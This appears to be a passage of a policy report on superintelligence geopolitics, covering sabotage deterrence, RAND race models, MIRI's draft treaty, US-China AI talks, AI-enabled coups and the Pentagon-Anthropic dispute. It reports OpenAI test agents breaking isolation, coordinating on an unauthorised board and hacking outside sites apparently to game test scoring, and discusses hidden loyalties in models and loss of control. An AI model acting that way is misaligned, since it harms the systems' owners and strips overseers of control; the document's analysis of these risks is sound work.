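Hendrycks and Khoja describe sabotage as self-defence, because they think other states could treat a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call the threat "unilateral and coercive". The critics seem to have the stronger legal case. Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be legal but preventive war usually is not, and an attack on an unfinished AI project would normally be preventive.

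Delaney and Wildeford also compare MAIM unfavourably with mutual assured destruction, in which each side can retaliate even after a surprise attack and will usually know whom to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja say the difference doesn't matter, because MAIM aims to disable a project before it succeeds and doesn't depend on retaliation or on anyone knowing who was responsible. They liken it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is not very encouraging, because the results of the 2025 strikes were uncertain and a larger war followed within a year.

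Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace was stable because neither side could gain by striking first. MAIM relies on each side being able to gain by striking first. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives this worry some formal support. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. The United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in the model they compete by sabotaging each other, so the threat of sabotage doesn't prevent a destructive contest. The danger gets worse when the model adds decisive new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of striking first.

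In March 2026, three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck data centres belonging to Amazon, whose cloud service many Middle Eastern companies use. The Intercept (2026) calls this the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that two sites in the United Arab Emirates were hit and a third in Bahrain was damaged.

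The strikes show that a government at war may treat a company's data centre as a target, but they tell us little about whether a government would launch a preventive attack in peacetime. Iran was already under bombardment when it struck, its targets were outside the United States, and it was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Mueller expects that the United States and China might attack each other's AI industries in a war over Taiwan, whatever they thought about AGI. Delaney agrees that such attacks would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun.

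### Advice to consider striking China first

Most discussions of MAIM are about China sabotaging an American project. Stokes considers the reverse in his August 2026 CNAS report, *Superpowers and AGI*, which recommends a planning exercise on "when and how the United States might intervene" to keep China from building AGI. The options he wants officials to study range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, including strikes before China has finished an AGI system. He also asks them to weigh the risk that strikes would lead to general war.

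OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, presents CNAS's recommendation as a proposal to attack and says it was widely criticized as reckless. CNAS recommends something narrower, an exercise that might conclude that strikes would be a mistake. The CNAS report also advises Washington to open diplomatic channels with China on AI and to develop better ways of tracking progress towards AGI.

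Studying the options in advance is sensible, because officials who had never considered them might choose badly in a crisis. But publishing the idea has told Chinese planners that a prominent American think tank wants Washington to examine strikes on their data centres. That gives them a reason to hide their best work, which would make China's progress even harder to judge. An American president could end up deciding whether to attack a nuclear power over a system that China may not have or even be trying to build.

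### Alternatives to the threat of sabotage

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough. His plan, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, therefore also includes better intelligence on Chinese AI and enough investment to keep the United States from falling far behind. Its main element is resilience. The government would disperse and protect data centres and prepare hospitals, power grids and the public for attacks that use AI.

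This plan suits a world in which AI improves gradually. Mazarr expects the main danger to be a series of separate harms, such as a terrorist designing a disease or an AI system attacking infrastructure, and sabotaging a rival's data centres would do little to prevent them. If a sudden breakthrough occurred, the plan's promises would face the commitment problem, because a country about to be overpowered would have little reason to keep its word.

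Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy is meant to work whatever course AI takes. The United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter its adversaries' new military uses of AI, rather than aim to win the AI race or slow it. The two authors take the idea from changes that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. A government that was confident of surviving a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack early, and its rival would gain less from attacking.

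In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts the ways of averting an attack on AI projects into three groups:

| Approach | Examples | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and pre-empt | Hidden or stronger sites, spare capacity, action against the attacker's weapons | Most of the expense comes early, and an attacker can choose whatever remains exposed |
| Threaten and respond | Retaliation against the attacking state | Threats over small attacks may not be believable, and the victim may not know whom to punish |
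| Reassure and reward | Openness, shared technology, joint development | Reputations change slowly, and either side can break the arrangement |

Threats work best against large attacks, because nobody could launch a wave of missiles at American data centres anonymously. Small acts of sabotage are harder to deter. Retaliating in kind might not help, since a country that is losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own AI industry in exchange for damaging the leader's. Reassurance matters most when a government is desperate. Mueller recalls that Japan went to war in 1941 because its leaders could not accept the alternative, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same way if they were about to decisively lose the race to AGI.

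A government cannot fully combine these approaches. If it protects its data centres completely, it cannot also leave them exposed to reassure a rival, and sharing technology may calm the rival but also make it stronger. Mueller thinks most measures to protect an AI industry threaten nobody, because they add little to a country's power to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, and would treat heavy protection as a sign that a country was preparing to seize control.

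Which of them is right depends on what the rival fears. If Beijing mainly fears American missiles, a well-protected data centre in Texas does it no harm, but if it fears the AI system inside, the protection removes its last chance to stop that system. Better methods for tracing an attack to its source avoid this problem, and Mueller considers them desirable in every case, since they would make sabotage riskier without protecting a dangerous project from inspection or negotiation. None of these measures would prevent an accident inside the data centre, and if its operators lost control, strong defences could make it harder for outsiders to shut the system down.

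## How the danger of losing control changes the choice between racing and agreement

A government that fears an AI accident may object even to a project run by an ally or a domestic company, because operators with good intentions can still lose control of a system. If it fears domination instead, its objections depend on who is building powerful AI and what they want it for.

A country that builds powerful AI gets most of the benefit, but every country shares the danger. Suppose one of ten countries has an AI project that would bring it 5 units of benefit but has a 10% chance of causing an accident that does 20 units of harm to each country. The builder expects a net gain of 5 − 2 = 3, so it goes ahead. The other nine each expect to lose 2, or 18 in total, even though no country wants to hurt another.

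The fear of domination and the fear of losing control also call for opposite responses. A country that fears domination can build its own system, and if it succeeds, neither side dominates. But a second project makes it more likely that someone loses control of an AI. If two projects each have an independent 10% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 19%.

People might lose control of AI models because of how developers make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model's behaviour comes from an automated training process, not from code that engineers write line by line. The process sets hundreds of billions of numbers, sometimes trillions, and nobody can read from them how the model will act in an unfamiliar situation. Models also learn to exploit loopholes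 in the way people score them, which researchers call reward hacking.

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, fear that a superintelligence trained this way could permanently take power from people. Researchers disagree about the risk. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

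### Intrusions by OpenAI's agents

In 2026 governments had real cases to consider, all involving AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online without step-by-step instructions. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a New York company whose website hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report on the incident.

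METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. On that reading, they were seeking a better score by means their operators had not allowed, which is far less alarming than trying to seize power.

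The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI also acknowledged its agents had hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal. This is a clearer case of cross-border harm than the one involving Hugging Face, which is American, like OpenAI. Australia is a US ally, but its government had no say in how OpenAI supervised its agents.

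Axios reported in September that US Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. Internationally, the worry is that a government could mistake such an accident for an attack. In a November article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which The Straits Times quotes, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He found it unclear how either government would convince the other that it had not ordered an attack. OpenAI took a week after the July attack ended to trace it to its own agents. If a similar intrusion had happened in China, the US government could not have truthfully explained it to Beijing during that week, because OpenAI did not yet know the cause.

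OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had identified them, so this was a temporary failure of control. The incident provides little evidence about how likely a much more capable system would be to escape permanently. But it shows that a leading developer failed to isolate agents it knew to be skilled hackers, and a foreign ministry could object to that without believing in superintelligence.

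### RAND's model of the race

A government that fears both domination and accidents has reason both to speed up and to slow down. The RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses game theory to work out when each reason outweighs the other.

In their model, two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives up some precautions. Exactly one of them will develop AGI and receive A. The other receives B, its gain from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the chance for the country that keeps the baseline pace falls to x, which is below 50%. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers the harm from loss of control, misuse such as new biological weapons, and conflict between great powers.

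A country's expected payoffs are therefore:

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep to baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Accelerate** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the rival accelerates, the country loses c whatever it does, and it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating too. If the rival keeps to the baseline, the country gains the same amount by accelerating but also loses c, so whether it should accelerate depends on which is larger.

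When (0.5 − x)(A − B) is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both accelerate, although each would be better off by c if neither did. When c is larger, they are in a coordination game. Mutual restraint is then stable, because neither country gains by being the only one to accelerate. Mutual racing is also stable, because no value of c makes restraint the better reply to a rival that is already racing. In this model, fear of an accident can therefore make an agreement possible, but it cannot stop a race that is under way.

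### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose first place is worth 10 and second place 2, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50% to 80%. The gain from accelerating is then 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. If c is below 2.4, both countries race. If c is above 2.4, they might both race or both hold back.

In the model, both countries lose c as soon as either accelerates, even if the careful one finishes first. For an accident caused by the winning system, it may be more realistic to assume that both countries lose K only if an accelerated project wins. Accelerating alone is then worth 8.4 − 0.8K, compared with 6 for mutual restraint, so it is better only if K is below 3. Against a rival that is racing, a country gets 6 − K by racing and 3.6 − 0.8K by holding back, so racing is better only if K is below 12.

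| Loss (K) | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7.6 | 2.8 | 5 | Both race |
| 5 | 6 | 4.4 | −0.4 | 1 | Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable |
| 15 | 6 | −3.6 | −8.4 | −9 | Both hold back |

Below 3, both countries accelerate. Between 3 and 12, either outcome can last. Above 12, restraint is best whatever the rival does, because a careful country still has a 20% chance of finishing first and preventing the loss of control. This last result assumes that the race ends when one country wins. If the loser still finished its dangerous system a month later, control would be lost anyway, and RAND's original rule would be more accurate.

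K is an expected loss, so a 5% chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 100 counts as 5. One unconvinced government can be enough to produce a race that the other badly wants to avoid. Suppose both put the loss from a catastrophe at 100, but one puts its probability at 2% and the other at 10%. The first has K = 2 and races whatever the other does. The second has K = 10 and would much prefer mutual restraint, but it knows its rival will race. It expects −4 if it races too and −4.4 if it holds back, so it also races.

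Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the risks in the same way, which they list as a limitation of their model. This limitation matters a lot in practice. President Trump has called superintelligence, his preferred name for AI in general, "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Chinese leaders who took the danger more seriously would have to plan for an American government that did not share their concern.

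### How much trust restraint requires

When both outcomes are stable, each government's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hold back. With K = 5, a country that holds back gains 1.6 if its rival does the same and loses 1.4 if the rival races. Holding back is therefore better if the country thinks its rival is more than 47% likely to do the same.

| Expected loss | Confidence needed if only an accelerated winner causes the loss | Confidence needed under RAND's rule |
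|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67% | 60% |
| 5 | 47% | 48% |
| 10 | 7% | 24% |

A government that is very worried about an accident can therefore accept an agreement with weak inspections, while one that is only slightly worried needs to be fairly sure that the other side is complying. Abraham and colleagues' main practical conclusion is that the two countries need ways to share information and verify each other's commitments.

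Real governments can change course as the race goes on, so the RAND study also has a version with many rounds. In each round there is a probability p that nobody develops AGI. The countries then collect an interim return from the AI they already have. If both stay at the baseline, each receives C. A country that accelerates alone receives F. If each country picks one pace and keeps to it, mutual restraint is stable when

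(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

Suppose p is 0.9, giving AGI a one in ten chance of arriving each round, and the other numbers stay the same. If accelerating brings in an extra 0.2 a round, for example from selling better models, c must exceed 4.2 instead of 2.4 for restraint to be stable. If accelerating instead loses 0.2 a round, perhaps because accidents drive away customers, c only has to exceed 0.6. Profits from fast development can keep a race going even between governments that are quite worried about where it leads, while minor accidents might help slow it.

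Governments might also each threaten to race permanently if the other ever does. When AGI seems far off, this threat can sustain restraint as long as each government does better in each round when both hold back than when both race. As AGI gets closer, the threat weakens because a country that cheats may win before the punishment has much effect. The threat is also useless if nobody notices the cheating.

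Philip Root's 2026 model for RAND is even more pessimistic about competition, because the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. But Root also extends the model to include existential and systemic risks that build up over time, such as misaligned AI or the spread of dangerous systems. These shared risks could create conditions for cooperation to limit that spread. In both RAND models, a common danger is the most likely way out of the contest, but it is not sufficient. A government that fears an accident could also see sabotaging a rival's project as a safety measure, which is part of the reasoning behind MAIM.

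### Whether a race to superintelligence defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman go further, arguing that anyone with a good reason to race has a stronger reason not to. They start from the belief, already held by supporters of a race, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and they take no position on how likely an accident is.

An AI system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. If its makers lost control, they would face the threat they had hoped to pose to their rivals. The system would give them a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, since otherwise other states would have time to build their own. Researchers consider loss of control most likely when growth is very fast. Racing adds to the danger by pushing developers to finish before they have adequate controls.

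A country that avoided both a war and an accident would still face a problem at home. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to dominate other states would give whoever controls it more power over their own citizens than democratic checks could restrain. A race makes this worse because the project has to be fast and secret, which leaves the public out.

The argument does not apply to a government that expects only a modest advantage from being first, though such a government also has less reason to race. The danger favours restraint only when the expected loss is large compared with the prize, so higher stakes are not enough by themselves. In the worked example, mutual restraint becomes stable when K is more than three-eighths of the difference between first and second place. If the prize and the danger both double, a government that preferred racing before still prefers it.

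How likely a loss of control must be to make mutual restraint stable depends on how a government compares an accident with defeat. Suppose losing control would reduce each country's payoff by 100. With the numbers above, a 3% chance of that would make restraint stable. But suppose leaders think an accident would leave them no worse off than coming second, because they expect a victorious rival to destroy everything they value. Losing control then hurts only the winner, which ends up with 2 instead of 10, and racing alone remains attractive until the chance of losing control passes 37.5%. Katzke and Futerman's argument is convincing if leaders would rather live under a rival's dominance than risk extinction. Some leaders may not, especially if defeat would also mean losing power themselves.

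Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which states would prefer mutual restraint and will race only if they think others will. This matches the middle range of the worked example, where a government needs evidence that its rival is holding back.

### Whether anyone could verify restraint

Katzke and Futerman think such evidence can be obtained. They expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI, the conditions under which governments have successfully verified past agreements.

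Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, believe AI meets neither condition. They place it in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look almost the same and both sectors depend on it heavily. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about the country's army. To check what an AI model is for, inspectors might need to see its algorithms and training data, and how its owner uses it. A rival could use this information to find military weaknesses or copy commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an atomic energy agency for AI.

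These two positions assume different kinds of project, and Vaynman and Volpe's assumption is more accurate for now. In 2026, the most capable models came from companies that were also selling models to the public. The same staff and data centres can serve customers one week and work on a more dangerous system the next. A government programme in a remote compound, training a system far larger than any commercial model, might be as distinctive as Katzke and Futerman expect.

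Their own proposal is a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI visibly separate from civilian AI. Members might run military systems on distinctive hardware or isolated networks, or build in marks that others could check. Governments have separated similar technologies before. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos and kept the space rockets above ground, so observers could easily tell them apart. Companies might join the cartel to win government contracts or to avoid losing access to valuable markets.

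A cartel of this kind could make it easier to limit AI weapons, but it would do little about accidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, a commercial company, and the attack would still have happened if OpenAI had followed every rule for marking military systems. A government worried about loss of control needs to know what civilian developers are training and how well they contain it, which is the kind of information Vaynman and Volpe think states will refuse to share.

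### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues try to avoid this problem by checking computer chips instead of code. Their draft treaty of November 2025 would stop progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which they say might take decades. The United States and China would lead an executive council, and nearly every other country would eventually join. They estimate that an American pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else did.

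The treaty would measure each training run by its total number of arithmetic operations:

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Scher and colleagues chose a low upper limit on training because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times that limit. Companies could keep running existing models, but they couldn't train anything on that scale again.

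The treaty would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might get half of that in practice. At that rate, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only about two weeks to reach 10²². The rule would therefore make a secret run above the upper limit very slow, but it would not stop small groups from secretly crossing the lower one.

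Governments would find existing chips by combining sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblower reports. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies can make them. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored facilities. Later, tamper-resistant features in the chips might show whether the owner was training a new model or running an old one.

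This reveals less than inspecting the models would, so it partly answers Vaynman and Volpe. But inspectors who worked inside a data centre every day would probably still learn something about its owner's business, and Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information.

Limits on chips alone are not enough, because better algorithms let developers get more from the same computing power. The treaty would therefore restrict research that advances towards superintelligence, and governments would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. This looks like the weakest part of the treaty. A country can count data centres, but a few researchers could work out a better training method with few chips and take it to a new employer.

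The treaty would also have to overcome the commitment problem that defeated the Baruch Plan. If the United States withdrew after five years, it could resume training on a larger scale than China because it has more chips. China would be relying on American restraint unless the treaty also evened out the two countries' stocks of chips. The United States, meanwhile, would be giving up its current lead in return for a promise. Scher and colleagues list the loss of that lead among the treaty's drawbacks.

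For violations, they propose sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, action to disrupt a forbidden project. Sabotage would remain possible, but it would enforce a rule both governments had already accepted, which gives it a better legal basis than a threat one state makes on its own. The inspections would also make a mistaken attack less likely.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and they describe smaller steps that could lead up to the treaty. They also warn that waiting may make verification harder, because chips may spread more widely and new methods may need fewer of them.

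### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed to much less. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that their officials had discussed AI during trade consultations before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. At the end of that week, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

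ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both promised another exchange by the end of November. Neither quoted passage limits what a company may train, so the agreement doesn't require anyone to slow down.

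The channel was still being set up in November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech that each side would use it to tell the other quickly about serious incidents involving its own models, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). He also said that the two countries planned to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. Under the RAND model, sharing testing practice may be the more important plan, because the two governments would be more likely to reach a similar estimate of the risk if their testers saw the same dangerous behaviour in their models.

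Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, a few days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions. The Chinese summary promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

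Bessent afterwards told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA notes that this did not appear in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. Even if well enforced, such a rule would cover only what armed forces deliberately let AI decide, so it would not apply to a company's AI agents that escaped from a test.

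On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had previously insisted that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China, so the announcement was at least a change of tone. By late November it was unclear whether officials had held the separate exchange promised in September. According to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two leaders were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

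Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, called an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He thought Trump felt free to approve talks because Trump was confident that the United States was ahead. If so, American interest in talks might fade as the lead shrinks, just when mutual suspicion would make them more useful.

A working incident channel could still prevent a war that neither side wanted, even if the race continued. It would help most in the case LaRoche describes, when one country finds the other's AI agents inside its infrastructure. Stephen Wu, an investor whom The Straits Times also quotes, points out that the channel's value depends on how the two governments define an incident and who answers at each end. It also depends on the companies, because neither government can report an accident that a developer hasn't noticed or has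 kept quiet about.

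## Why market-oriented governments both rely on and restrain their AI companies

The US government relies on its frontier AI developers for news of accidents and for models that its military and intelligence agencies use. Officials also have reasons to worry if one company pulls far ahead of the rest.

### What a government could lose to a dominant company

Public money drove American discoveries in nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, but private companies do most of the comparable work in AI. Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who observed in February 2026 that private spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research and development budgets of nearly every country. A government that lost the cooperation of its AI companies could not quickly replace their engineers or compute.

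How much this dependence matters depends partly on what the state holds after it buys a model. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes evidence that the government did not rebut. According to that evidence, once Anthropic has delivered a Claude model to the Pentagon's systems, it cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or switch it off. In a dispute, the Pentagon would therefore not lose Claude overnight, but it would lose access to the next model. Because AI improves so fast, it could soon be working with an outdated one.

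A company may also hold abilities that governments would normally treat as weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model that finds software flaws, to a group of partners. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, Mythos helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker could use the same ability to break into computers. Anthropic briefed senior American officials before giving outsiders access, but it chose the first users itself, whereas few governments would let a missile manufacturer choose its own customers.

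Market dominance would make both problems worse. Suppose the best model is worth 100 to a defence ministry and the second best is worth 90. The leading company can demand at most 10 in higher prices or unwelcome conditions before the ministry switches to its competitor. If the competitor falls behind and its model is worth only 30, the leader can demand up to 70. American competition law may not help much, because it allows a company to win a monopoly by making a better product.

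So far, competition has protected the US government. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told Anthropic that it would never hold a veto over his department and that he had many other suppliers to choose from. He could not have said this to a company with no close competitor.

### How a few people could use AI to seize power

The most serious fear is that the people who control the best AI could use it to overthrow the government or to make themselves impossible to remove. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make this case in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

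1. Anyone who wants to seize power illegally needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, and officials have to keep the country running.
2. These people can refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, for example, elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.
3. AI systems that could fight, spy and administer as well as people could take over this work, and they might obey whoever controlled them.
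4. A handful of people with such systems could then take power, or keep it, without having to persuade anyone else.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which a few people could gain this control. A leader could openly commission systems that obey only him, such as drones to replace officers who might refuse an illegal command. Developers could hide a loyalty inside a model, so that it works normally for the armed forces until whoever it secretly serves gives an order. Or a company could keep its most capable system for itself and use it to plan and hack while everyone else has weaker tools.

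The danger also comes from governments. A chief executive and a president might be most dangerous if they worked together, because the chief executive may have AI that the president lacks, but only the president has an army.

History strongly supports the first two steps of the argument. The third is a forecast, because armies and ministries still depend on people, most of whom current AI could not replace. Competition also reduces the risk, since no company can keep a decisive system to itself if a competitor has one nearly as good. Hidden loyalties are harder to rule out because nobody can determine a model's purposes by inspecting its weights. An army might buy autonomous weapons for years without discovering one, so a government has reason to worry well before AI is capable enough to carry out a coup.

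Davidson and colleagues recommend training models to refuse to help with coups, checking them for hidden loyalties, and spreading access to the most capable systems among several institutions. These measures would restrain presidents as well as companies. A government might therefore welcome the checks on a company's models but resist limits on its own use of them.

### What holds the government back

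A government that might restrain its AI companies also benefits from their growth. The companies pay for research and data centres that the state would otherwise have to fund or do without, and at the next election voters might blame a politician who drove that investment abroad.

Companies also lobby against rules, often by pointing to China. In 2018, senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of personal data. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he told them that if they restricted American innovation in areas such as facial recognition, the country would fall behind Chinese competitors.

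Many officials share this fear without prompting. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that "the risk of not being first is high", as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports. To someone who believes this, every month that a regulator delays an American company gives China an advantage.

The law also limits how officials can treat companies. The Constitution protects a company's right to criticise the government and its right to a fair process before officials penalise it. Officials can also use only the powers Congress has given them. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic tested these limits.

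### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

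In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its head, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

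Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would bar it from government work as a supply chain risk. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. He was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

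Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. An hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could work with Anthropic, even on civilian projects. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei new contract language and said they were "very close".

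The government first sought to use Anthropic's product on the government's own terms. Using the Defense Production Act would have gone further towards control by forcing Anthropic to supply its product for purposes it had refused to allow. Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic would have harmed the company without giving the Pentagon anything it could use.

Both sides had a reasonable concern. Hegseth held that elected leaders, not technology executives, should decide how the armed forces fight. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon call the company in real time whenever it needed an exception. A commander under attack might not have time to call. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty in operations if it reserves control over lawful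 military uses. Thayer writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump.

The two uses that Anthropic refused, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, are close to what a leader planning a coup would need. The leader could use surveillance to find opponents and autonomous weapons to replace soldiers who might refuse orders. That doesn't mean the Pentagon had any such plan. But the argument of Davidson and colleagues gives citizens a reason to want some limit on these uses, and to prefer that a legislature set it. Limits in a company's contract are a weak safeguard, because the government can turn to a company that doesn't insist on them. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

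### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company. A month later, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
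| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's criticism | Because of a contract dispute |
| Was a hearing necessary first? | Yes | No, a later one was enough |

Lin found that the government's whole written justification was a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might build hidden "backdoors" into Claude or disable it during a war. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. That left only its claim that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin held that the Pentagon could not punish a supplier for its opinions, though it could choose any supplier it liked.

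The concession put Claude on the same level as its competitors, but it did not show that any of them was free of hidden loyalties. A government worried about backdoors would test every company's models, and the Pentagon already tests each Claude model before approving it for operations.

The D.C. Circuit interpreted a broader law. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas held that a company "manipulates" a product if it trains the product to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's reasons. On this reading, the government could also exclude a software firm for being able to cut off customers who do not pay. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for hostile or deceptive acts.

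Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the court's majority relied partly on Anthropic's theoretical ability to send updates. The government had already dropped its claim that the company could tamper with a model after delivering it. The majority also cited Claude's earlier refusals of government requests, which Anthropic had since resolved.

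In April, during the war with Iran, the judges in Washington declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a conflict. Their estimate of the harm looks fair in hindsight, since Anthropic's reported value rose above $900 billion after the ban, though a smaller company might not have survived the ban.

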